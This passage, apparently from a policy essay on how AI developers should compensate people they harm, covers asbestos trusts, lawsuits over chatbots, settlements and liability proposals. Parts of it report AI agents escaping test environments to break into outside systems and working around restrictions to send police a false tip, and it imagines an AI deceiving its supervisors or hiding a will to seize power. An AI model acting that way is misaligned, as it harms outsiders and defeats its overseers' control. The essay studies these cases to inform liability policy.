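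A better defence is that a company has already promised its money to others. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A company with contracts like these may be unable to cut this year's expansion by even 2%. But it chose to sign them and could have set money aside for injuries first. Such commitments also make a real shortage more likely later, because the company will still owe the money if its revenue falls.

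### When a rich company still has to choose

A company may be short of qualified staff rather than money. Suppose only 20 engineers understand the company's models well enough to work out from its records whether a chatbot contributed to an injury, and the same engineers test new models for dangerous abilities. If each of the 2,000 claims takes one engineer a day, the claims will occupy all 20 for 100 working days, or about five months. The company can't train replacements that quickly, however much it pays.

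A rich firm can still use money to save its engineers' time. It could compensate everyone with a plausible claim and send only the doubtful claims to the engineers. If a full investigation would have ruled out 500 of 2,500 claims as unfounded, paying all 2,500 would cost an extra $200 million. The firm should usually accept that cost, because the alternatives are to make injured people wait or to release models without proper tests.

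The firm may also have to choose when victims and safety work both need money immediately, but usually only part of a debt is urgent. If 100 victims need surgery this month at $50,000 each, the firm can cover them with $5 million. If it needs the rest of its cash to stop an attack that has already begun, the other victims can wait and receive interest, which at 5% would be $20 million a year on $400 million. If a few victims need everything they are owed immediately, the firm should pay them in full before it pays the others anything.

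The hardest case is insolvency, when a company owes more than it has and can't raise the difference. It can't cover the shortfall by cutting expansion, because it has no money for expansion. A small developer could reach this point after causing a few serious injuries, and a catastrophe could bankrupt even the largest.

### How asbestos trusts divide a fund that is too small

Insolvent companies have had to divide their money among victims on a very large scale because of asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral that builders and manufacturers used widely in the twentieth century. Its fibres can cause lung disease and cancer, usually decades after people breathe them in, so when an asbestos company goes bankrupt, many of its victims don't yet know they will become ill.

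*Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), explains how American bankruptcy law deals with this. A bankrupt company can transfer its asbestos liabilities and some of its assets to a trust. The trust pays present and future claimants, and nobody can then sue the company over those claims. Companies had set up 60 such trusts by 2011, with about $37 billion in assets. By the end of 2010, the trusts had paid about 3.3 million claims, worth $17.5 billion.

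A trust first works out what each claim would be worth in full. If it can't afford that much for everyone, it pays each person the same percentage, which it calculates roughly as follows:

percentage = assets ÷ (value of present claims + expected value of future claims)

Suppose the AI firm is insolvent and has only its $1 billion. It owes $800 million to the 2,000 victims it knows about, and expects 2,000 more people with equally serious injuries to come forward over the next ten years. The total debt is $1.6 billion, so a trust would pay everyone 62.5% of what they are owed, or $250,000 each. If the firm paid the known victims in full, the later ones would get only $100,000 each.

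The Celotex Asbestos Trust pays people injured by a building-products manufacturer. Its rules (2021) require the trustees to set the percentage of each claim's value that the trust pays, so that it treats present and future claimants in substantially the same way. The trust has paid 7% since June 2023.

The trust that the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville set up in 1988 shows what can happen when a trust pays known victims too much. According to the U.S. District Court's *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (1995), the plan assumed that the trust would receive between 83,000 and 100,000 claims over its life, at an average of $25,000 each, and could pay them all in full. In 1989, its first full year, the trust settled 14,000 claims at an average of more than $40,000. By March 1990 it had received over 140,000 claims. That summer judges stopped it from paying anyone except people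 with urgent health needs or extreme financial hardship.

The court then compared two ways to continue. If the trust went on paying claims in full, it would run out of money in 2000, after paying 71,641 people and leaving 432,280 with nothing. If it paid 10% of each claim at first and 13.6% later, it could pay all 503,921 people. It would also pay out more in total, about $5 billion compared with $2.6 billion, partly because it would spend far less on lawsuits. The court thought some of these figures might be too favourable to the second plan, but even with more cautious figures, that plan came out more than $1 billion ahead. The court approved the second plan in 1995.

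Even 10% turned out to be too much. Weinstein and Lifland, the judges who supervised the trust, counted 580,414 claims by September 2002 (*In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig*, 2002). The trust had cut its payments to 5% the year before. A claimant could therefore get 100%, 10% or 5% of the same loss, depending mainly on when they applied.

Paying everyone the same percentage also didn't ensure that most of the money went to the people who were most ill. Weinstein and Lifland found that claims for conditions other than cancer had taken about 56% of the trust's payments until 2000, and 76% since then. Some of those claimants were seriously ill, but many had changes in their lungs that didn't affect their daily lives. The trust responded by demanding stronger evidence for some diseases. It also raised the full value of a claim from $200,000 to $350,000 for mesothelioma, a cancer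 that usually kills within two years. At a payment rate of 5%, someone with mesothelioma would still receive only $17,500.

The trust could have kept back more money for future claimants, but people who were already dying would have received less. Lederer (2005), the trust's chief financial officer, told the US Senate in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* that the trust had to rely on forecasts if current claimants or their heirs were to receive anything in their lifetimes. Lederer also reported that by 2005 the trust had received 77% more cancer claims than a 1993 forecast had predicted, and 163% more claims for other conditions.

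These trusts give a good reason not to pay known victims in full when others are likely to come forward. The later claimants have the same right to repair and differ only in that their illness took longer to appear. But the trusts don't justify making victims wait so that a company can protect people it hasn't harmed. Manville's future claimants had mostly breathed in its asbestos before the trust existed, so the company owed them compensation, not aid. Lederer notes that the trust may spend its money only on handling and settling claims, so it couldn't have funded safety research even if that would have saved more lives.

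An insolvent developer may be able to pay its victims partly in shares. Manville gave its trust 80% of its common stock as well as cash and bonds, so the victims gained if the company did well. A developer with valuable technology but little cash could also give its victims shares, and use some of its cash for urgent safety work. The shares might lose their value, so victims who needed treatment soon should get cash.

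A developer that doesn't know how many more people it has injured could also copy the cautious part of Manville's 1995 plan. The trust started by paying 10%, even though it expected to be able to afford 13.6%, and promised to top up earlier payments if it later raised the percentage. It never did raise it, but asking people who were already ill to give money back would have been even harder.

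## What AI companies have done for people they are said to have harmed

Companies accused of harming people with AI usually respond with a public statement, and much less often with money. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), the widest survey of these responses, covers 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public database of AI harms and controversies. It includes every complete entry submitted before December 2024.

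### What followed 1,060 recorded incidents

Three researchers read the entries and picked out 671 in which someone had taken substantial action, such as issuing refunds or redesigning a product. They used a random 200 of these to draw up a list of ten kinds of action, which they grouped under four goals. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, the summaries and linked news articles for all 1,060 incidents, and used it to list who had done what and assess whether each of the ten kinds of action had taken place.

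The published version gives the following results. An incident can count towards more than one goal.

| Goal | Actions that count | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Public outcry; statements by those responsible | 54% |
| Attribution | Investigations; legal action | 47% |
| Remedy | Fines and other penalties; compensation; removal of content or product recall | 25% |
| Reform | Redesign; ending a product; changes to law or policy | 20% |

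An earlier draft put remedy at 15% and reform at 28%. The figures changed because Xiao and colleagues moved removals and recalls from reform to remedy. Removing a harmful image or recalling a car stops the harm from continuing but doesn't compensate anyone, so 15% is closer to a measure of the repair meant in the repair-first claim.

Even 15% is too high for that purpose, because it includes fines, which usually go to governments. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, for example, Facebook had to pay a $5 billion fine for misusing its users' data. The people harmed received compensation in only 65 incidents, or 6%. In one of these, a Milan court ordered Google to pay €3,800 to an entrepreneur whose reputation its search suggestions had damaged. In another, a background-checking company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million for people affected by their inaccurate reports.

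The figure for acknowledgment is also inflated, because it includes denials. The most common action was a statement from whoever was responsible, which appeared in 541 incidents (51%). In one, Tesla released a car's logs to suggest that the driver, not its software, had caused a crash.

To test the automated coding, the researchers labelled 20 incidents by hand for each kind of action, 200 in all. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched theirs 87% of the time on whether an action had taken place and 79% of the time on who had taken it. For compensation, they matched in 16 cases out of 20. Four errors are too few to show whether the model mostly missed real payments or recorded payments that nobody had made. If it found only 60% of the real payments and recorded no false ones, the true number would be about 108 incidents, or 10%, which is still a small minority.

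A larger problem is that the database depends mainly on news reports. Journalists are more likely to cover a famous company or a shocking injury, and they seldom hear about private refunds or confidential settlements. The data also stop at a fixed date, so a company involved in an incident in autumn 2024 had only weeks to pay anyone before the cutoff. The database lists Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, as a new legal action. The lawsuit led to a settlement more than a year later.

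In many of the incidents, no developer was at fault. The study's perpetrators include people who used AI to cause harm, such as a Massachusetts man arrested for cyberstalking after he allegedly used AI tools to make fake nude images and impersonate his victim. The study also groups companies that only used an AI system with companies that built one. The 6% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of valid claims that developers have paid. Calculating that share would require deciding in each case whether the developer contributed to the harm and was at fault.

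The study gives good evidence that companies talk about harm far more often than they pay for it. AI companies made statements in 489 incidents and provided compensation in 53. In at least 436 incidents, then, they made a statement but provided no compensation. They may have owed nothing in some of these, but it would be surprising if that were true of nearly all of them.

### Claims against OpenAI

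The main claims against OpenAI are still allegations. In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the cases came from several California counties and concern GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT. By December, the number of coordinated suits had grown to 33.

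Coordination saves judges from deciding the same questions dozens of times, but it can also make victims wait. Murphy paused all the cases until the court system assigned a judge to run them. Two plaintiffs had opposed coordination. One was Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025. The other was First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman. Fortune (2025) reports that Adams's son killed her and then himself, and that her heirs are suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. They allege that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother.

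OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued it over his death. In November 2025 it denied causing his death, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use, partly by getting around its safeguards. Both statements could be true without settling the case, because a chatbot that recommends a helpline can still do harm in other replies, and if a 16-year-old could easily get around the safeguards, they may not have been good enough.

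Three of the newest suits show how much the claims differ. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents the plaintiffs, announced them in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family alleges that ChatGPT steered him towards philosophical subjects he hadn't raised, and persuaded him over time that living meant suffering and that dying would set him free. They say that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count shows what the conversations were about, but a court would need the full record to work out how they affected him.

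The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are alive. They allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic, and their lawyers say they are now recovering. If their allegation is true, OpenAI could still pay for their treatment and lost earnings.

Other suits accuse OpenAI of contributing to attacks on strangers. A woman is suing over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to throw out her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

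That defence would be harder to make about the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an attacker killed and injured people at a school on 10 February 2026. In seven federal suits reported by Michigan Public (2026), victims' families say that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but never told the authorities. If so, the company knew far more than it says it knew about the Florida gunman. Its fault would then depend on what the flagged messages contained and how serious a threat they seemed at the time.

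OpenAI replies that it is hard to decide when to report users to the police. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes Kwon, the executive responsible for the investigations and legal teams. He says that staff work hard to set standards for reporting users and try to spot signs of violence while protecting users' privacy. He also says he thinks about the victims and their families every day. This is a serious answer to the claim that the staff didn't care, and reporting every violent message would expose many harmless people to the police. But sympathy doesn't pay for an injured child's care, and whether OpenAI owes that money is still in dispute.

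Judges' rulings so far have mostly decided whether and where a case can continue. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that Seeborg didn't think related cases in state court would resolve all the claims. The plaintiffs still have to prove their claims.

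On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight suits against OpenAI. They say the company told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the dangers the states cite range from encouraging suicide and violence to giving bad medical and tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida sued in June over similar concerns.

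The states coordinated the eight suits, hired the same lawyers and used long identical passages, so the suits are better seen as one set of accusations that eight courts will examine than as separate investigations. They may do little for particular victims. A state can accuse a company of misleading the public without showing that the company injured any one child, and if the state wins a penalty, it usually keeps the money unless a judgment or settlement directs it elsewhere.

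### Two developers that settled

Character.AI and Anthropic have both agreed to pay people who sued them. Garcia sued Character.AI for negligence after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide in 2024. The company argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's replies as speech, and that product liability law doesn't cover services or the ideas they convey. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her case to continue.

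In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The companies didn't disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the payments came close to what the families had lost. A family may have good reasons to accept secrecy, such as avoiding years in court and keeping a child's private conversations out of the news, but other injured users then can't use the amount to judge their own offers.

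In November 2025, Character.AI also stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It made this large change before it settled, and the change could count as part of a remedy under the UN principles.

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The settlement covers about 480,000 books, so it comes to roughly $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees. Where an author and a publisher both hold rights to a book, they share the payment. A federal court gave the agreement preliminary approval in September 2025.

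The payment is for piracy, not for training AI on books. The judge, William Alsup, had ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on the books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic emphasised the fair use finding and said the settlement resolved the remaining claims. A novelist whose book Anthropic had bought and scanned would therefore get nothing, even if Claude now competes with them for readers.

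Still, this settlement is the clearest example of a leading AI developer paying a large number of people for something it did to them. Anthropic agreed to pay after a judge had ruled against it on part of the case and a trial was approaching, so the settlement is better evidence of what legal pressure can achieve than of what companies will do unprompted. It also fits the separate-accounts reading of the repair-first claim, because Anthropic continued its safety research while it arranged to pay the authors and didn't ask them to accept the research as payment.

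### Workers and neighbours

People who don't use a company's products can find it harder to get anything from it. In January 2023 TIME magazine reported on workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, who had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect them. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contract paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Some said the work had left them mentally scarred.

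Sama said it had offered counselling. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling, could refuse tasks without penalty, and would see only a limited amount of disturbing material. If OpenAI believed this, it was less at fault than a company that knew of the conditions and ignored them. But it had commissioned the work and knew what the texts contained, so it had good reason to check.

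Sama ended the contract eight months early, in February 2022. This stopped the exposure but didn't treat anyone who was already ill. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid tasks, and some lost their jobs. In 2023 former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate how such contractors treated their staff.

Better conditions are possible, at least on a small scale. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes Tattle, an Indian non-profit technology group that builds datasets to help detect online abuse. One of the researchers worked with Tattle for eight months in 2024 and took part in 12 interviews with its staff and contributors. In one project, 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, wrote 2,000 Hindi prompts to test whether language models respond safely to hate and sexual crime.

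Tattle paid them 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for such work in India. They worked in groups for no more than 90 minutes a week, could see the material only during those sessions, and had access to therapists. Tattle later divided the leftover money among them, which added about $10.50 per session to each person's pay. Even if all 23 had attended all six sessions, their pay would have totaled only about $4,200.

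That is a tiny sum for a large AI developer, but 2,000 prompts is also a very small dataset, and Tattle expected funders to find its approach too expensive for a much larger one. It also chose people who knew a lot about abuse and mostly cared more about the project than the pay, so the study doesn't show how the approach would work for thousands of people who need the income.

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues leave open whether data work can be reparative. They describe repair partly as acknowledging people harmed by online abuse and giving them a say in how others use the data. Tattle has found this difficult, and hasn't settled whether social media companies should pay for its list of abusive terms or get it free, or whether contributors should share any income. Most contributors thought Tattle should decide, and some were willing to give the list away if it might protect even a few more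 people.

This is a broader kind of repair than a remedial duty requires. Tattle didn't cause the abuse, so its work is aid, and paying contributors well is fair treatment, not compensation.

The best-known dispute with neighbours is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry and poor air quality. In June 2025 lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that they intended to sue, saying xAI had run as many as 35 turbines without the required permits. xAI said its temporary turbines complied with the law. In July the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

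The permit set limits on future pollution but provided no money for medical care. The city council also decided to spend a quarter of the property tax it collects from xAI on neighbourhoods within five miles of the site. This could help the people most exposed to the exhaust. But the spending can't count as compensation from xAI, because the company would owe the tax even if its turbines were clean, and the council decides how to spend it. No one has shown which residents, if any, the turbines made ill.

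### Harm to outsiders during testing

In 2026 developers also affected outsiders while testing their own AI agents. In the most serious known case, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Who contributed to this harm is clearer than in the cases about suicide. OpenAI built the agents, set the test and ran it, so it can't blame a user's decision. Its admissions also make the basic facts harder to dispute. If it failed to take reasonable precautions, it owes Hugging Face the cost of investigating the break-in and repairing any damage, and it may owe something to customers whose data the agents exposed.

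The known lawsuits over the incident do not aim to compensate Hugging Face, though either could make future tests safer. Iowa's suit includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, but that claim belongs to the state. Four advocacy groups sued in November for an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI change its conduct.

Anthropic disclosed less serious incidents in a report of 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and everyday work at the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. Often it had worked around a restriction. In one case from July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

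The police system treated the tip as spam, so it probably did investigators little harm. They complained mainly that nobody detected and reported what had happened for two months, which they called unacceptable. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, and it cut off live internet access for all its internal tests. That was a substantial precaution, and little compensation may have been due. But a false tip can waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person. They can't correct the mistake unless they know the tip is false, so above all Anthropic owed the police a prompt warning.

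### Grants for general benefit

Developers and the foundations connected to them have also given large sums to people who have no claim against them. The OpenAI Foundation's $130 million in AI resilience grants is one example. In December 2025, the foundation also announced $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 American non-profits.

Judging by their stated purposes, none of these grants compensates people for harm by OpenAI's products. Some of the money could still reach those people. A youth charity, for instance, might use its grant to counsel a teenager whom ChatGPT had harmed, but it would do so because the teenager needed help, and would help one who had never used a chatbot for the same reason. The grants for research on young people come closest to repair, as offsets aimed at the same kinds of injury alleged in the lawsuits.

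The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors depended on how many books it had pirated and what a jury might have awarded, while the OpenAI Foundation could choose how much to give and to whom. Comparing that sum with the Foundation's $130 million therefore doesn't show that one developer cares more about repair and the other more about the future. There is also no total for what OpenAI owes injured users, because the courts haven't decided whether it owes them anything.

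However, the OpenAI Foundation itself is a defendant in at least two of the earlier suits that Bernard and Hendrix link to. If those plaintiffs win and insurance doesn't cover the award, the foundation might have to pay them with money it could otherwise have spent on grants.

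## How liability law ties payment for past harm to prevention

Compensation is for injuries that have already happened, but expecting to pay it can change how a company behaves beforehand. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would prevent five injuries a year, each worth $1 million in damages. A developer that expects to pay those damages comes out $3 million a year ahead by installing the safeguard, while one that expects never to pay them saves $2 million a year by leaving it out. A rule that makes developers pay can therefore serve both repair and prevention without anyone having to rank them.

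How much liability prevents depends partly on what the victim has to prove. Under negligence law, that is the developer's failure to take reasonable care, which courts tend to read narrowly. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that when someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer skipped a standard test, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. A developer that has run the standard tests then has little legal reason to do more, even if its engineers know the tests miss things.

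Weil would instead treat training and releasing advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things are strictly liable, so they pay for the harm that results however careful they were. This is close to Honoré's view that those who gain from an activity should bear its losses. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, or to wait until someone finds them. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil says courts could make this change without departing far from existing law, but probably won't unless someone persuades them that AI is unusually dangerous.

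### When the harm is larger than the company

Even strict liability works only if the company can pay. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when it has too little money to compensate its victims in full. Suppose a firm with $5 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and could halve that risk for $20 million. Halving it would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, far more than the precaution costs. But because the firm can't lose more than $5 billion, its own expected loss would fall only from $5 million to $2.5 million, so it saves money by doing nothing. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that companies respond to this incentive.

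Insurance raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Weil told AXRP that liability policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they assess new rules, so a policy of that size would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. Courts usually award less per death, partly because damages leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim, so companies have too little reason to avoid causing that loss.

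After the worst disasters there might be no courts, or nobody left to sue. Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $80 billion. The gamble is bad for the world even without counting future generations, but liability for actual harm would do almost nothing to discourage it.

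### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. They would pay *punitive damages*, which courts can add to a victim's compensation.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it uses deception and coercion, and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each. Their compensation comes to $10 million, which the company can afford. But a system that deceives its supervisors to fill a drug trial might have done something far worse. If the jury finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Weil would divide that amount among the participants as punitive damages,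 giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer's conduct was expected to cause.

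The last fraction adjusts the award for how closely the accident is connected with the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity that measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when precautions reduce the risk of this accident. If precautions that halve the risk of the accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable accidents the system might cause. Deceiving trial participants would probably have a high elasticity and misquoting a train fare a low one. If the figures were 1 and 0.2, punitive damages per dollar of harm would be five times as high for the deception as for the misquoted fare.

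Suppose a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, which makes N $100 million. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing one smaller accident that would cost its victims $10 million, so the accident's expected cost before release, CT, is $1 million. With only one kind of accident, the last fraction is 1. If the accident happens, the victims' compensation is ten times CT, so the punitive damages are ten times N, or $1 billion. Before release, the developer had a 1 in 10 chance of paying that $1 billion, so it expected to pay $100 million in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

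This result depends on what CT means, and Weil is inconsistent about that. He defines CT as expected harm, but then says that estimating it just means working out how much harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT is $10 million, so the punitive damages are only $100 million. The developer would have expected to pay $10 million, a tenth of what the risk was worth. The drug trial example has the same problem, because it divides $2 billion among the participants without considering how likely the accident was. If the chance of the accident was 1 in 10, the punitive damages would have to be $20 billion, or $200 million per participant.

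The first reading fits Weil's aim better, since he wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. It also makes it harder for a developer to lower its expected punitive damages without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If the developer halves the chance of the small accident to 1 in 20 but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the first reading doubles the punitive damages for that accident to $2 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $100 million. On the second reading, the damages stay at $100 million, so the developer's expected payment falls by half.

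### Who should receive the money

A participant who has lost $100,000 has a claim to $100,000, and perhaps to an apology and some assurance about the future. The other $20 million reflects a danger to everyone, most of whom will never know about the trial. If Byrne is right that nobody owes compensation for a risk that causes no harm, the extra money isn't compensation. It is better seen as a price for taking the risk, and the participants have no special claim to it.

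There are still practical reasons to give the participants some of the punitive damages. Investigating an AI company is expensive, and people with small losses may not bother to sue if they can recover only those losses. A fraction of $20 million would be plenty of encouragement. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that part of the punitive damages could go into an AI safety fund. This seems fair because the rest of the world shared the risk, provided that the participants are fully compensated first. That order would matter in a bankruptcy, because a $2 billion claim for the fund could otherwise take most of the money available for $10 million in injuries.

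The developer also shouldn't control the fund, because it could then count research it had already budgeted for. Outsiders would have to run the fund or check that the spending was additional.

### Objections to the proposal

Weil's proposal faces two large obstacles in American law. Courts generally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted maliciously or recklessly, and a developer might create a serious risk without doing either. The US Constitution also limits the size of awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the ordinary compensation would be lawful, and the award in the drug trial would be 200 times that compensation. Weil replies that punitive damages should exist mainly to deter conduct that compensation alone deters too little, and that such deterrence can be necessary even when the defendant acted without malice. State courts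 or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. He admits that courts are unlikely to do so unprompted, and the constitutional limit might remain even if a legislature acted.

The proposal also requires juries to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, which nobody knows. Experts disagree enormously about it, and a jury that chose 0.02% where another would have chosen 0.2% would award a tenth as much. Weil argues that regulators who decide how strict to be must also estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and must do so before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows how the system failed, and its estimate doesn't have to be accurate each time, as long as juries are not biased in one direction and companies can roughly predict what they will pay. This is a good reply to the demand for precision, but a company could still have to pay ten times too much because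 of which jury heard its case.

A deeper worry is that companies might prevent the accidents without removing the danger. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, an online discussion, Weil accepts that liability could give them strong incentives to do this. He therefore wants courts to give heavy weight to the elasticity of each accident. That helps when accidents occur, but a developer whose model caused none would owe nothing under the formula, even if it had trained the model never to misbehave in small ways while leaving it willing to seize power when it could.

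Near misses also have to be much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can account for disasters up to 1,000 times as large as the largest sum a company can insure. If that sum is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion, but with only ten near misses per catastrophe it falls to $100 billion. The proposal therefore deals much better with disasters that kill thousands of people than with those that worry its supporters most, such as human extinction, which is far outside this range. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion, so even if a near miss were certain to happen first, the award would be eight times what an insurer would pay. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 10, the award would have to be $800 billion.

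Liability also doesn't cover every way a company can add to the danger. If one company publishes its model and a frightened rival then releases another model too early, the rival's victims could not plausibly sue the first company. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whom Weil was answering, concluded that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill the gaps. Since those gaps include extinction, there is only a weak case for making liability the main protection against catastrophe, even if it should clearly be part of that protection.

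### Making companies pay before an accident

Insurance can charge a company for a risk before anything goes wrong. By February 2026, the proposal included insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk by Weil, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). A developer that thought its model was safe would then have to convince an insurer, which has its own money at stake. The law would have to make insurance compulsory, because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure itself against losses it would never pay. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that insurers know very little about how likely AI catastrophes are, and may not learn much for some time. Without a good estimate of the risk, an insurer can't charge a safe developer much less than a reckless one.

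Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government replace the insurers. Trout doubts that courts could find reliable links between small accidents and catastrophes, and thinks that companies facing Weil's damages might spend money on lawyers before safety. Instead, a developer would pay a fee each time it trained a large model, and the government would cover the liability if a disaster followed. The fee would depend on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, including developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that were more common than respondents had predicted. The fee calculation for each developer could exclude that developer's own answers, so that it couldn't use them to lower its fee.

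The two schemes differ in when and how often companies pay. Suppose ten developers each create $100 million of expected catastrophic harm, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss. Under Weil's scheme, about one of them will pay $1 billion and the rest nothing, while under Trout's, each pays $100 million. Trout's version is easier to budget for and doesn't depend on near misses, but the experts must estimate the risk before seeing how the system fails.

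Trout proposes spending part of the fees on safety research that developers choose to support, with the government adding more when several of them back the same project. Under the standard matching formula, four developers that gave $1 million each would secure $16 million for a project, while one developer that gave $4 million would get no addition. This could produce research that every company needs but none wants to fund alone. The research wouldn't compensate the victims of a disaster, so the government would still have to pay them itself.

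*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. It suggests looking at nuclear power, where private insurers pay first, national funds pay next and groups of states guarantee the rest. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also caps what nuclear companies can owe. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, because a company has no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap. A guaranteed public fund may be the best way to make sure that disaster victims receive something, but it can make a disaster more likely unless companies pay for the risk in advance.

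### A shield for companies that publish safety plans

An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have let safety work reduce what a developer owed for *critical harms*. The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

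A developer would not have been liable for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol before releasing the model, and had published a report on its risk assessments when the model came out. A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to follow European safety rules or let a federal agency test its models.

Suppose a developer carelessly overlooks a fault in its filters, and an attacker uses the model to make a nerve agent that seriously injures 150 people. Under SB 3444, the developer would owe the victims nothing if it had published the right documents and kept to its protocol. If the attack had injured only 90 people, all 90 could have sued. The old English rule that made it cheaper to kill than to maim had the same defect of letting a wrongdoer pay less for doing more harm.

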